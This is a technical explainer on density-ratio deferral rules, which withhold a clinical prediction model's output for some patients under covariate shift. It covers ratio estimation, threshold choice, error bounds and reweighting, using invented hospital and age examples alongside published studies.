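# Density-ratio deferral rules for clinical prediction models under covariate shift

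## What are covariate shift and deferral in clinical prediction?

Covariate shift occurs when the mix of patients differs between a clinical prediction model's training data and the setting where clinicians use it, but the relationship between patients' characteristics and the outcome stays the same. Deferral guards against errors that this shift may cause by withholding the model's prediction for some patients and leaving the decision to a clinician. A density-ratio deferral rule defers a patient when similar patients are much more common in the deployment population than in the training population.

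A clinical prediction model uses a person's characteristics to estimate either a quantity, such as their blood pressure, or their probability of an event. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, work through a typical case, a logistic regression with eight predictors that estimates the chance of death within 30 days of a heart attack. The model was developed on data from 2,188 patients in the western United States, of whom 135 died. On 38,642 other patients from the same dataset, it still ranked people well by risk but overestimated the risk of those with predicted probabilities above 20%. Riley and colleagues expect larger changes in performance when a model moves to a setting with a different case mix, the clinical term for the make-up of a patient group.

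### The two populations and the density ratio

Suppose Hospital A trains a model to predict death within 30 days of admission, and Hospital B, whose patients are older, adopts it. The figures below are invented and use age group as the only patient characteristic.

| Age | Share of patients at A (training) | Share of patients at B (deployment) | Density ratio | Risk of death at both hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
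| Under 65 | 50% | 20% | 0.4 | 2% |
| 65 to 79 | 40% | 40% | 1 | 6% |
| 80 and over | 10% | 40% | 4 | 15% |

Hospital A's patients are the training population P, and Hospital B's are the deployment population Q. A real model uses many patient characteristics, and x stands for all of them together. The densities of patients with characteristics x in the two populations are p(x) and q(x), and the density ratio is w(x) = q(x)/p(x). Patients aged 80 and over are four times as common at B as at A, so their ratio is 4. The average ratio over the training population is always 1 (here 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 4), so if the ratio is above 1 for some patients, it must be below 1 for others.

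This is covariate shift because the last column is the same for both hospitals. The overall death rate is higher at B (8.8%) than at A (4.9%) only because B has more old patients.

If A never admitted anyone over 80, p(x) is zero for those patients and the ratio is undefined. Every kind of patient in deployment must therefore also occur in training, a condition statisticians call overlap. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, give the example of a heart failure dataset that contains only men, which no reweighting can turn into a sample of the general population. Theoretical work often makes the stronger assumption that the ratio has an upper bound, as *Certify or Refuse* (2026) does. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) addresses the harder case in which the ratio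 is unbounded and not known in advance.

Covariate shift can make a model perform worse even though the true risk of each kind of patient is the same in both places, because the model only approximates that risk. An undated tutorial, *Covariate shift*, demonstrates this on real records of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It splits one dataset into a study population of 15,000, in which most patients reached intensive care after a long delay, and a target population of 8,000, in which most went there at once. A logistic regression fitted to the study population had an AUC of 0.59 on study patients held back for testing. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. On the target population, the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. The AUC of gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees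 and can fit nonlinear relationships that a linear model cannot, fell from 0.60 to 0.58.

This happened because sepsis spiked among patients who went straight to intensive care. Among other patients, the rate tended to fall as the delay shortened. The linear model extended that trend, so it assigned its lowest risk to the patients whose true risk was highest. Its average prediction for the target population was 3.0%, compared with an observed rate of 5.0%, while gradient boosting averaged 4.3%. Both models were weak from the start and the figures come from one run, so they are more useful for illustrating the mechanism than for estimating its size.

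Dockès and colleagues found a similar pattern with age in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They trained models on 90,000 participants to predict who smoked. Models trained on younger people did worse on older people than models trained on older people. Dockès and colleagues also tried importance weighting, the more familiar use of the density ratio, which weights each training patient by w(x) so that the weighted data resemble the deployment population. Weighting helped a linear model but harmed gradient boosting, which did better than the linear model with or without the shift. The same change in age can therefore reduce one model's performance much more than another's.

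### Changes in prevalence and in the link to the outcome

Dockès and colleagues define prevalence shift, often called prior probability shift or label shift, as a change in how common the outcome is, while patients who have it look the same as before and so do patients who lack it. The higher death rate at Hospital B is not an example of this. Under prevalence shift, the probability of the outcome for a given patient does change. If 40% of patients at a specialist clinic have a disease and only 10% do at a general practice, a patient whose findings imply a 50% chance at the clinic has a chance of about 14% at the practice. Bayes' rule gives the correction without a new model, but it requires the new prevalence, which can be hard to obtain.

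*A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) describes a model that researchers developed with secondary-care patients to diagnose deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein. When others evaluated it in primary care, where fewer patients have a clot, its sensitivity and specificity were lower. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a clot whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without one whom it does not flag. For a fixed cut-off, neither depends on how many patients fall into each group, so the lower prevalence alone cannot explain the drop. Presumably the patients within each group also differed. Moving a model between hospitals often involves several kinds of shift at once.

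Concept shift is a change in the link between characteristics and outcome, so that two patients with identical records face different risks in the two settings. Better treatment is one cause. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) reports that one-year relative survival in multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer, rose from 69% in 1973 to 82% in 2013. A model trained on the earlier patients would overstate the risk of the later ones, even those with identical records. The paper also describes a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low risk because hospitals had been giving them more intensive care.

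The density ratio depends only on characteristics, so it cannot reveal such a change. If asthma is equally common at two hospitals, its ratio is 1 at both, even if one hospital gives patients with asthma no extra care and the low prediction is dangerous there. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, point out that a hospital cannot directly test before deployment whether the link has stayed the same, because it does not yet have the new patients' outcomes.

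Authors use these terms differently. Chen and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in the link, while most others use it for a change in prevalence. Wan and colleagues use "covariate shift" for any change in the patient mix, whether or not the link holds. Their example is a model for adults that researchers test on children. This example does not fit the narrower sense used for Hospitals A and B if age is among the characteristics, because the two populations then do not overlap.

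### Selective prediction and the risk-coverage curve

Selective prediction is any scheme in which a model answers some cases and defers the rest. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, define it as a pair of functions. One, f(x), is the ordinary prediction. The other, g(x), equals 1 if the model keeps the patient and 0 if it defers. Two quantities describe how the pair performs:

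- Coverage is the average of g(x), the share of patients whom the model keeps.
- Selective risk is the average of the loss multiplied by g(x), divided by coverage. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, selective risk is the error rate among kept patients.

Geifman and El-Yaniv take both averages over a single population. Under covariate shift, the choice of population matters. Hospital B needs the averages over its own patients, Q, and *Certify or Refuse* defines the two quantities that way. A rule that defers every patient makes no errors, so *Certify or Refuse* assigns infinite risk to any rule with zero coverage to avoid classifying it as perfectly safe.

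Suppose we rank ten patients at Hospital B from the most to the least confident prediction. The model is wrong about the patients ranked 5th, 8th and 10th, and the hospital defers the least confident predictions first.

| Patients kept | Coverage | Errors among them | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |
| 1 to 9 | 90% | 2 | 22% |
| 1 to 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 1 to 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% |
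| 1 to 6 | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 1 to 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 1 to 4 | 40% | 0 | 0% |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. Some authors instead plot accuracy against the share of rejected cases, which gives the same information, and many summarize the curve by the area under it. Deferring more patients usually lowers the selective risk, but not always, as *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) notes. Here, deferring patient 9, about whom the model was right, raises the selective risk from 22% to 25%.

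Deferring patients at random would leave the selective risk at 30% on average, so any improvement comes from the ranking. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two rankings on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% when they ranked images by the network's highest output score, and more than 20% when they ranked them by how much the network's answers varied as parts of it were randomly switched off. A density ratio is another way to rank patients and can be evaluated with the same curve.

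### Chow's cost of abstaining

The curve shows the performance at each level of coverage, but not which level to choose. Chow (1957) developed a way to choose while working on machines that read printed characters. He assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss.

Suppose there are two outcomes, death and survival, and let r be the patient's probability of death. If an error has a loss of 1 and a deferral has a loss of c, predicting the more likely outcome has an expected loss of min(r, 1 − r). Deferral has the lower expected loss when min(r, 1 − r) exceeds c, so the model should defer when r lies between c and 1 − c, and never when c is above one half. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example of c = 0.2, where the model predicts only when the probability is below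 20% or above 80%.

Clinical errors are rarely equally harmful. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) states that, for any loss function, a model should make the prediction with the lowest expected loss, but defer if that loss exceeds the loss from deferring. If missing a death has a loss of 5, a false alarm 1 and a deferral 0.5, the model should defer patients whose risk of death is between 10% and 50%.

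Such costs are difficult to set, as Geifman and El-Yaniv point out. They instead fix an acceptable error rate and have the model predict as many cases as possible without exceeding it. A hospital could also fix the coverage, perhaps because its clinicians can review only a limited number of cases, and then minimize the risk. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) calls the first option bounded improvement and the second bounded abstention.

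Chow's rule does not use the density ratio. Under covariate shift, a patient's true risk is the same at both hospitals, so if the model's probabilities are exact, Hospital B should defer the same kinds of patient as Hospital A, however common they are. The ratio can help only if the model's probabilities are wrong more often for kinds of patient that were rare in the training data.

### Four reasons to defer

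A hospital may defer because the prediction is uncertain. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) call this ambiguity rejection and attribute the uncertainty to two causes that more training data would not remove. First, the recorded characteristics may not determine the outcome, so one patient may die while another with an identical record survives. Second, the model may be too simple to represent the true relationship, like the linear model in the sepsis example. The model can then be confident but wrong, and a rule that relies on its stated probabilities will miss the error.

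A model may also defer because the patient is unusual compared with its training data, which Hendrickx and colleagues call novelty rejection. A broken sensor or a disease missing from the training set can produce an unusual record. An out-of-distribution score measures how unusual a record is, and computing it needs no data from Hospital B.

A density-ratio rule instead defers when patients like the current one are far more common in deployment than in training. Suppose Hospital A's training set has 50,000 patients, of whom 5,000 (10%) are 80 or over, while the same age group makes up 40% of admissions at Hospital B. An out-of-distribution score would not flag an 85-year-old, because patients of that age are common in the training set. But the density ratio is 4, so a rule with a threshold τ of 3 defers every patient in this group, or 40% of Hospital B's admissions. The rule can also fail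 to defer when training data are scarce. If an inherited disorder affects one patient in 10,000 at both hospitals, the training set contains about five cases, yet the ratio is 1 and the rule does not defer. The rule also ignores the prediction itself. Hendrickx and colleagues note that a separate rejector like this can be placed in front of any existing model, but often rejects less well because it cannot learn from the model's mistakes.

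Finally, a rule may defer a case because the clinician is likely to do better, which depends on both the model's error rate and the clinician's. If the model is wrong for 30% of patients in a group and clinicians are wrong for 40%, the model is still the better guide. Learning to defer addresses this directly by training the deferral rule on examples of both the model's and the clinicians' decisions.

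Shift particularly weakens the first of these reasons. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested abstention on artificial data, photographs with five grades of corruption, and cancer images from a hospital system outside the training data. As the shift grew, accuracy on the kept cases fell further below what an ideal ranking would have achieved, so abstention no longer singled out the easy cases. This supports adding a check for unfamiliar patients, but it does not favour the density ratio over an out-of-distribution score. Clinical studies of deferral mostly test rules based on uncertain predictions or on patients who are unusual for the training data. Their results apply to a density-ratio rule only to the extent that it would have deferred the same patients.

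## How does a density-ratio deferral rule work?

Suppose Hospital B wants a density-ratio deferral rule for the model that Hospital A trained. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect the records that trained the model and recent records from Hospital B, with the same characteristics coded in the same way. B's records need no outcomes, so B can start before the model goes live. It does need A's records, which a commercial supplier may not release.
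2. Estimate the density ratio w(x) from the two sets of records.
3. Choose the threshold τ.
4. Compute the ratio for each new patient. Defer the patient if it exceeds τ, and otherwise show the model's prediction.
5. Collect new records and re-estimate the ratio as B's population changes.

The rule does not change the prediction model, so Hospital B can adjust τ without retraining anything. *GLiDE* (2026) distinguishes this kind of deferral, which the user imposes after the model has run, from an "I don't know" answer that a model learns to give during training.

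### The domain classifier

The ratio can be estimated with a domain classifier, an ordinary classifier, such as a logistic regression, trained to distinguish deployment records from training records. This avoids the most obvious method, estimating p(x) and q(x) separately and dividing, which can give poor results when there are many characteristics (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2022, *Mandoline*).

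Suppose B pools n_train training records with n_deploy deployment records. Among records with characteristics x, the expected number from deployment is proportional to n_deploy × q(x), and the expected number from training is proportional to n_train × p(x). The chance that such a record comes from deployment is therefore

s(x) = n_deploy q(x) / [n_deploy q(x) + n_train p(x)].

Dividing s(x) by 1 − s(x) removes the shared denominator:

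s(x) / (1 − s(x)) = (n_deploy / n_train) × w(x).

Rearranging gives the formula for the ratio:

w(x) = (n_train / n_deploy) × s(x) / (1 − s(x)).

Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift*, derive the same result from Bayes' rule. They emphasize that neither density needs to be known, because the classifier only has to model one yes-or-no variable. They also note that Prentice and Pyke used a similar formula for case-control studies in 1979.

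With 10,000 training records and 2,000 deployment records, a patient to whom the classifier gives s = 0.6 has a ratio of (10,000 / 2,000) × (0.6 / 0.4) = 7.5, so a rule with τ = 5 defers the patient. Of 100 pooled records like this one, 60 come from deployment, which is 3% of all deployment records, and 40 come from training, which is 0.4% of all training records, so similar patients are 7.5 times as common in deployment. With these sample sizes, s = 0.5 corresponds to a ratio of 5, and a patient who is equally common in both populations has s of about 0.17.

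### Why the classifier must be calibrated

The formula uses s as a true probability, so the classifier must be calibrated, meaning that 60% of the records that receive s = 0.6 should come from deployment. If only 40% do, the true ratio is 3.3 and the rule has deferred patients it should have kept. The same error in s changes the ratio more as s approaches 1. In this example, raising s from 0.90 to 0.95 raises the ratio from 45 to 95.

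A common software setting that gives the two groups equal total weight during training, even when their sizes differ, can cause a similar error. A classifier trained this way behaves as if n_train and n_deploy were equal, so the sample-size factor should be 1. The patient with a true ratio of 7.5 would then receive s = 0.88, and applying the factor of 5 would give a ratio of about 37.

Deferral does not need an accurate ratio for every patient, because the rule only uses whether the ratio is above or below τ. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) makes this point about a different ratio, between two idealized distributions. In the example above, calibration matters most near s = 0.5. If B instead sets τ to defer the 10% of patients with the highest ratios, it only needs to rank patients correctly by ratio.

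### The membership model in epidemiology

Clinical epidemiologists fit almost the same classifier to measure how closely new patients resemble those used to develop a prediction model. They do this because a model's good performance on new patients may only mean that the two groups are similar. In *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) proposed a membership model, a logistic regression that predicts whether a patient belongs to the development sample or the validation sample. Its c-statistic, or AUC, summarizes how well it separates the two samples, and a value near 0.5 means that they are nearly indistinguishable.

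Debray and colleagues applied it to a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, developed on 1,295 primary-care patients. The c-statistic was 0.56 for one group of primary-care patients, 0.71 for another and 0.68 for a group from secondary care, so the setting alone was a poor guide to how closely a group resembled the development sample. In the second primary-care group, 46% of patients had an abnormal D-dimer, a blood test for clotting, compared with 69% in the development sample and 52% in secondary care. *Predicting prolonged work absence due to musculoskeletal disorders* used the same method to compare its development and validation samples.

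The membership model differs from a domain classifier in two ways. It predicts membership of the development sample, so its output corresponds to 1 − s. It also includes the outcome as a predictor, so Hospital B could not fit it before observing outcomes. Without the outcome, its predictions convert directly into density ratios, and its c-statistic would show B early on how the rule is likely to behave. A c-statistic near 0.5 means that most ratios are close to 1 and a threshold of 5 will defer almost nobody, while one near 1 means that the populations barely overlap.

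### Direct estimators

Other methods estimate the ratio without a classifier. Least-squares importance fitting looks for the function ŵ(x) with the smallest squared error, averaged over the training population P:

½ E_P[(ŵ(x) − w(x))²].

The true ratio w(x) is unknown, but the method does not need it. Expanding the square gives ½ E_P[ŵ(x)²] − E_P[ŵ(x)w(x)] plus a constant. Multiplying by w(x) turns an average over P into an average over Q, so the middle term equals E_Q[ŵ(x)]. The method therefore minimizes

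½ E_P[ŵ(x)²] − E_Q[ŵ(x)],

and B can estimate both averages from its two sets of records. Patients aged 80 and over make up 10% of A's patients and 40% of B's, so they contribute ½ × 0.1 × ŵ² − 0.4 × ŵ. This is smallest at ŵ = 4, the correct ratio.

With many characteristics, the estimate is a weighted sum of functions that each measure similarity to one sampled patient. The original method requires the weights to be non-negative. An unconstrained version called uLSIF drops that requirement and sets any negative ratio to zero (*Extreme Dimension Reduction for Handling Covariate Shift*, 2017). The solution then has an explicit formula, as does the score for leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests the fit on each record in turn. *Condition Number Analysis of Kernel-based Density Ratio Estimation* (2009) lists both as advantages.

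KLIEP, the Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure, minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the deployment population and the reweighted training population. This divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. In practice, it maximizes the average of log ŵ(x) over deployment patients while holding the average of ŵ(x) over training patients at 1.

Kernel mean matching assigns each training patient a weight, chosen to bring the weighted average of the training patients as close as possible to the plain average of the deployment patients after mapping both groups into a space of many derived features. Bickel and colleagues explain that, with a suitable mapping, matching these averages matches every moment of the two distributions, including their variances and correlations. The method produces weights only for the training patients, not a function that can score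 a new patient, so it is better suited to reweighting than to deferral.

All of these methods have difficulty when the true ratio is very large. Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, replace it with a relative density ratio, which compares deployment with a mixture of the two populations:

w_α(x) = q(x) / [αq(x) + (1 − α)p(x)] = w(x) / [αw(x) + 1 − α].

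The relative density ratio cannot exceed 1/α, even for patients who never occur in training. RuLSIF estimates this ratio by minimizing the squared error, averaged over the mixture of the training and deployment distributions. Setting α to zero gives uLSIF. In simulations with 300 draws from each of two distributions, the estimates generally improved as α increased.

The relative ratio ranks patients in the same order as the ordinary ratio, but it needs a different threshold. With α = 0.1, a ratio of 7.5 becomes 4.5, and a threshold of 5 becomes 3.6. With α = 0.5, no patient can score above 2, so a hospital that kept τ at 5 would defer no one.

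### Choosing the threshold

Suppose Hospital A's model is wrong for 4% of patients under 65, 8% of those aged 65 to 79 and 20% of those aged 80 and over, and the density ratios of the three groups are 0.4, 1 and 4. With these invented figures, Hospital B has the following options.

| Threshold τ | Patients deferred | Share of B's patients deferred | Error rate among kept patients |
|---|---|---|---|
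| 5 | None | 0% | 12% |
| 3 | 80 and over | 40% | 6.7% |
| 0.5 | 65 and over | 80% | 4% |

If B's clinicians can review up to half of all patients, the workload limit rules out τ = 0.5, and τ = 3 gives the lowest error rate of the rest. With many characteristics, the ratio takes many values, and B can set τ at the ratio's 90th percentile to defer 10% of patients. It must calculate the percentile on its own patients, because a threshold that defers 10% of patients at A would defer 40% at B. Setting τ by workload requires no outcome data, but it does not control the error rate. The workload can also drift, and *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying real-world shifts, notes that models have trouble maintaining a desired abstention rate when the population changes.

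A hospital can also weigh the loss from deferring a patient against the loss from an error, as Chow did. If deferral loses 15% as much as an error, B should defer only the oldest group, whose error rate is 20%. If it loses 5% as much, B should also defer patients aged 65 to 79. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) applies the same comparison to cases unlike the training data. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026), the loss from deferral includes the expert's time and mistakes. For example, if an error loses 1,000 units, a review loses 50 and clinicians are wrong about 8% of the patients they review, deferral loses 130 units on average. Deferral is then worthwhile only where the model is wrong more than 13% of the time.

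B does not yet have outcomes for its patients, but it can estimate these error rates from patients at A who were not in the model's training data. Patients with the same ratio are over-represented at B by the same factor, so the mix of patients within that group is the same at both hospitals. Under covariate shift, the model's error rate in the group is therefore also the same. The estimates are least certain where the ratio is high, because A has few such patients.

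The third option is to set an error limit and choose the highest τ that meets it. A limit of 7% gives τ = 3. B estimates the error rate among the patients it would keep by weighting each kept patient at A by w(x). Of 1,000 patients at A, 500 are under 65 (w = 0.4), with 20 errors, and 400 are aged 65 to 79 (w = 1), with 32 errors. The weighted error rate is (0.4 × 20 + 1 × 32) / (0.4 × 500 + 1 × 400), or 6.7%, as in the table.

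An estimated error rate can fall below the limit by chance. In *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021), Park, Lee and colleagues address this for models that give a set of possible answers, a related problem. They choose a threshold on the model's prediction score that keeps an upper confidence bound on the error rate below the limit, and they allow for uncertainty in the density ratios. An error limit also doesn't restrict how many cases people must review. According to *ASPEST* (2023), meeting a target accuracy under shift can leave coverage (the share of cases the model handles) low and require a great deal of human work.

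### Re-estimating the ratio

A threshold based on last year's patients may not suit this year's. B can detect a change by estimating the density ratio between older and newer records, as *Change-Point Detection in Time-Series Data by Relative Density-Ratio Estimation* (2012) does with RuLSIF. If the two sets differ clearly, B should refit the rule. The new sample must include the patients the rule deferred. Otherwise, the groups it defers most often will appear rarer than they are, and their ratios will fall.

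Re-estimating the ratio can also change decisions for reasons unrelated to the model's accuracy. If patients aged 80 and over fall from 40% to 20% of B's admissions, their ratio drops from 4 to 2, and a rule with τ = 3 stops deferring them even though the model is still wrong for 20% of them. B therefore needs to reconsider τ each time it re-estimates the ratio.

### Reweighting the training data

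The same ratio can instead help improve the model through importance weighting. Gao, Mar and Chen (2021), in *More Generalizable Models For Sepsis Detection Under Covariate Shift*, tested this on records from intensive care units in the United States. They used six vital signs to detect the onset of sepsis, with data from 1,431 patients who had it and 1,600 who did not.

The records lacked exact admission times and locations, so Gao and colleagues created an artificial shift. They used a clustering algorithm to divide patients into two groups by systolic and diastolic blood pressure, the two most useful predictors, then trained models on one group and tested them on the other. The table shows the AUC on the test patients. The last row comes from cross-validation on both groups together, which removes the shift.

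| Weights | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.673 | 0.773 | 0.694 |
| Kernel mean matching | 0.684 | 0.791 | 0.706 |
| RuLSIF | 0.707 | 0.778 | 0.715 |
| Random forest domain classifier | 0.676 | 0.773 | 0.715 |
| Logistic regression domain classifier | 0.680 | 0.782 | 0.711 |
| No shift | 0.790 | 0.820 | 0.802 |

The best weights recovered about 30% of the logistic regression's loss in AUC. The gains for the random forest and neural network were smaller, and their reported intervals overlapped those of the unweighted models. Gao and colleagues suggest that simpler models benefit more because they cannot fit the whole population well, so it matters more which patients they fit best. Dockès and colleagues' results with smokers fit this explanation.

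Weighting also improved the logistic regression's Brier score (the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes) from 0.250 to between 0.211 and 0.235, depending on the weights. But for the neural network, kernel mean matching and RuLSIF worsened the score from 0.210 to about 0.235, even though the AUC rose. When Gao and colleagues changed the link between vital signs and outcome instead, no weighting method restored performance.

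This was a severe test because dividing patients by blood pressure leaves little overlap between the two groups, whereas two real hospitals would usually share more kinds of patient. The study used the ratios only as relative weights, so omitting the sample-size factor from its domain classifier formula makes little difference to training. The omission would, however, put the ratios on the wrong scale for a fixed τ.

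In a more recent study, *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern of benefits. They used six hospitals' records of patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver, and weighted the training data towards the typical patient mix and outcomes reported in a meta-analysis. This improved calibration in most settings but barely changed how well the models ranked patients. The result is a weaker guide to what Hospital B could expect, because the target was a broad population and not one hospital's records.

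Reweighting and deferral can work together because they help with different patients. Reweighting improves the fit for patients who are under-represented in the training data but still present in reasonable numbers. When the training data includes very few patients of a given type, each receives a large weight and the model depends heavily on a handful of records. With deferral, the model does not make predictions for patients of that type.

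The benefit shows in the effective sample size, which *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) calculates as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If A reweights 1,000 training patients to match all of B's patients, the effective sample size is about 480. If B defers everyone aged 80 and over, A can drop the 100 training patients in that group and reweight the other 900 to match only the patients B keeps, which raises the effective sample size to 750. B should choose τ after this retraining, because the new model will make different errors.

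## Does a high density ratio mean the model is likely to be wrong?

When a group of patients has a high density ratio, any mistake the model makes on that group will be more common at Hospital B than at Hospital A. If the ratio is 10, a mistake that affects 0.1% of A's patients will affect 1% of B's. A high ratio does not, on its own, mean that the model is wrong about a patient. The main argument for deferring patients above a threshold is that it limits how much more common these mistakes can become.

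### A bound on errors among kept patients

Let e(x) be the probability that the model is wrong about a patient with characteristics x. Under covariate shift, e(x) is the same at both hospitals, because the model makes the same prediction and the outcome has the same probability. Let e_P be the model's overall error rate in the training population, measured on patients whose records did not train it. If the ratio is known exactly, the share of B's patients whom the model keeps and gets wrong is

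Σ q(x)e(x) = Σ w(x)p(x)e(x) ≤ τ Σ p(x)e(x) ≤ τ × e_P,

where each sum covers only patients with a ratio of at most τ. The first inequality replaces every ratio with τ, the largest value the rule allows. The second adds the model's errors on A's patients with higher ratios. Patients who never occur at A have no finite ratio, so the rule must defer all of them, and the bound then holds even without overlap.

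*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) uses the same reasoning to bound deferrals instead of errors. If a model defers on a share r of training cases, then the cases that it defers on and that are at most Λ times as common in deployment as in training make up at most Λr of all deployment cases.

The bound is on errors as a share of all B's patients, so dividing it by coverage gives a bound on selective risk. To calculate it, B needs only the ratios and the model's overall error rate at A, which a supplier might publish without releasing results for individual patients. If B has those individual results, it can estimate the actual error rate by weighting, as shown earlier.

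### A worked example with age

Suppose age is the only characteristic and follows a normal distribution at each hospital, with a mean of 60 at A and 70 at B and a standard deviation of 10 at both. Dividing the two densities gives

w(x) = exp((x − 65) / 10).

The ratio is 1 at age 65 and grows by a factor of about 2.7 for every ten years of age. It reaches 5 at age 81, so a rule with τ = 5 defers about 13% of B's patients. About 2% of A's patients are that old.

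If the model is wrong for 2% of A's patients, at most 5 × 2% = 10% of B's patients can be kept and given a wrong prediction. With 87% coverage, the selective risk is at most 11.5%. The true figures depend on the ages at which the model makes its mistakes. In every row below, the overall error rate at A is 2%.

| Error rate by age | Wrong at B without deferral | Kept and wrong at B with τ = 5 | Selective risk with τ = 5 |
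|---|---|---|---|
| 2% at every age | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| 1% up to 75, 16% above | 5.6% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| 100% above 80.5, otherwise 0% | 14.6% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 100% from 77.8 to 81.1, otherwise 0% | 8.4% | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| 4% below 60, otherwise 0% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.7% |

In the first row, the bound of 10% is almost six times the true figure. Clinicians review 13% of patients, but the model is no more accurate on the rest than on all patients. In the second and third rows, errors are concentrated among older patients, and the rule lowers the selective risk. In the fourth, the errors fall just below the threshold, so the rule does not defer those patients. In the last, the model is always right about the patients the rule defers, so deferral slightly raises the selective risk.

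The third row shows the largest share of B's patients that the model could get wrong without deferral, and the fourth shows the largest share with it. In this example, the rule reduces that share from 14.6% to 8.4%. This reduction is useful if B knows nothing about where the errors fall, but it does not show that the rule will improve accuracy for a particular model.

A lower threshold does not always give a better bound on selective risk. The bound falls from 11.5% at τ = 5 to 6.5% at τ = 1, but rises to 8.6% at τ = 0.5. At that threshold, the model keeps only 12% of B's patients, so even a few possible errors could be a large share of those kept.

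### How many patients the bound requires B to defer

The rule defers all patients above the threshold, but the same bound can be met with fewer deferrals. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* defines a quantity that measures the minimum:

D_k(P‖Q) = Σ max(q(x) − k × p(x), 0).

This excess mass is the share of B's patients with a ratio above k, minus k times the share of such patients at A. When k is 1, it equals the total variation distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is zero when no patient has a ratio above k.

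A rule can defer exactly this share by making some decisions at random. It defers each patient with probability max(0, 1 − k/w(x)). With k = 5, it never defers an 80-year-old, whose ratio is 4.5. It defers 32% of 85-year-olds, whose ratio is 7.4, and 59% of 90-year-olds, whose ratio is 12.2. Among patients with a ratio above k, the share of B's population that it defers is

q(x) × (1 − k/w(x)) = q(x) − k × p(x),

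and adding this up over all such patients gives D_k. The patients it keeps are never more than k times as common as they were at A, so the share kept and wrong is still at most k times the error rate at A.

The table compares the two rules in the age example.

| τ or k | Age at which the ratio reaches this value | Deferred by the threshold rule | Deferred by the random rule (D_k) |
|---|---|---|---|
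| 1 | 65 | 69% | 38% |
| 2 | 72 | 42% | 19% |
| 5 | 81 | 13% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 88 | 3.6% | 1.0% |

No rule can guarantee the bound with fewer deferrals. If a rule kept more than k × p(x) of some kind of patient, and all the model's errors were on patients of that kind, the share of patients who were both kept and given a wrong prediction would exceed the bound.

The random rule would be awkward in a hospital, because it could defer one of two identical 90-year-olds and not the other. *Towards optimally abstaining* uses it as a step in a proof, and its proposed algorithm does not require either density to be known. The comparison still shows that, at τ = 5, about two-thirds of the threshold rule's deferrals are unnecessary for the bound, so B has to justify them in another way, such as consistency or evidence that the model is less accurate for older patients.

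The same paper gives an example in which a moderately high ratio is harmless. Suppose A's patients are spread evenly from age 20 to 80 and B's from age 20 to 50. Every patient at B has a ratio of 2, so a rule with τ = 1.5 would defer all of them, even though half of A's patients were in the same age range. The total variation distance is 0.5, but D_2 is zero. The model's error rate at B can be at most twice that at A, so if it is 2% at A, it cannot exceed 4% at B. Unless deferring a patient is less than 4% as bad as an error, B would do better to defer no one.

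### Easy unfamiliar patients and difficult familiar ones

The objection to the rule is that the ratio measures how much more common a kind of patient has become, while the benefit of deferral depends on how often the model is wrong about them. In the age example, an 88-year-old with several failing organs has a ratio of 10, but a model may correctly predict death using the organ failure alone. A 60-year-old whose risk of death is close to 50% has a ratio of 0.6, so the rule leaves the prediction to the model, even though any prediction will be wrong about half the time.

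Deferral lowers the selective risk only if the model's error rate is higher among deferred patients than among kept ones. This is plausible when the training data contain few patients with a high ratio, but a high ratio does not guarantee that there are few. A group can be four times as common at B as at A and still have thousands of patients in A's training set.

A high ratio does sometimes indicate a problem. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a model trained before 2019 to find abnormal lung scans, which might miss abnormalities caused by COVID-19. Individual scans from the new patients might look normal, but a large number of similar scans would be suspicious. An out-of-distribution score could miss this, but the density ratio could reveal it because the ratio depends on how common such scans are in deployment.

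Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on lower-case handwritten letters, then built a test set with many copies of letters it misread. A method that chooses which cases to reject without using the test set cannot detect this repetition. In a second test, they mixed capital letters with the lower-case ones. The simplest version of their method, which compares unlabelled training and test cases, achieved high accuracy while rejecting mostly repeated or capital letters.

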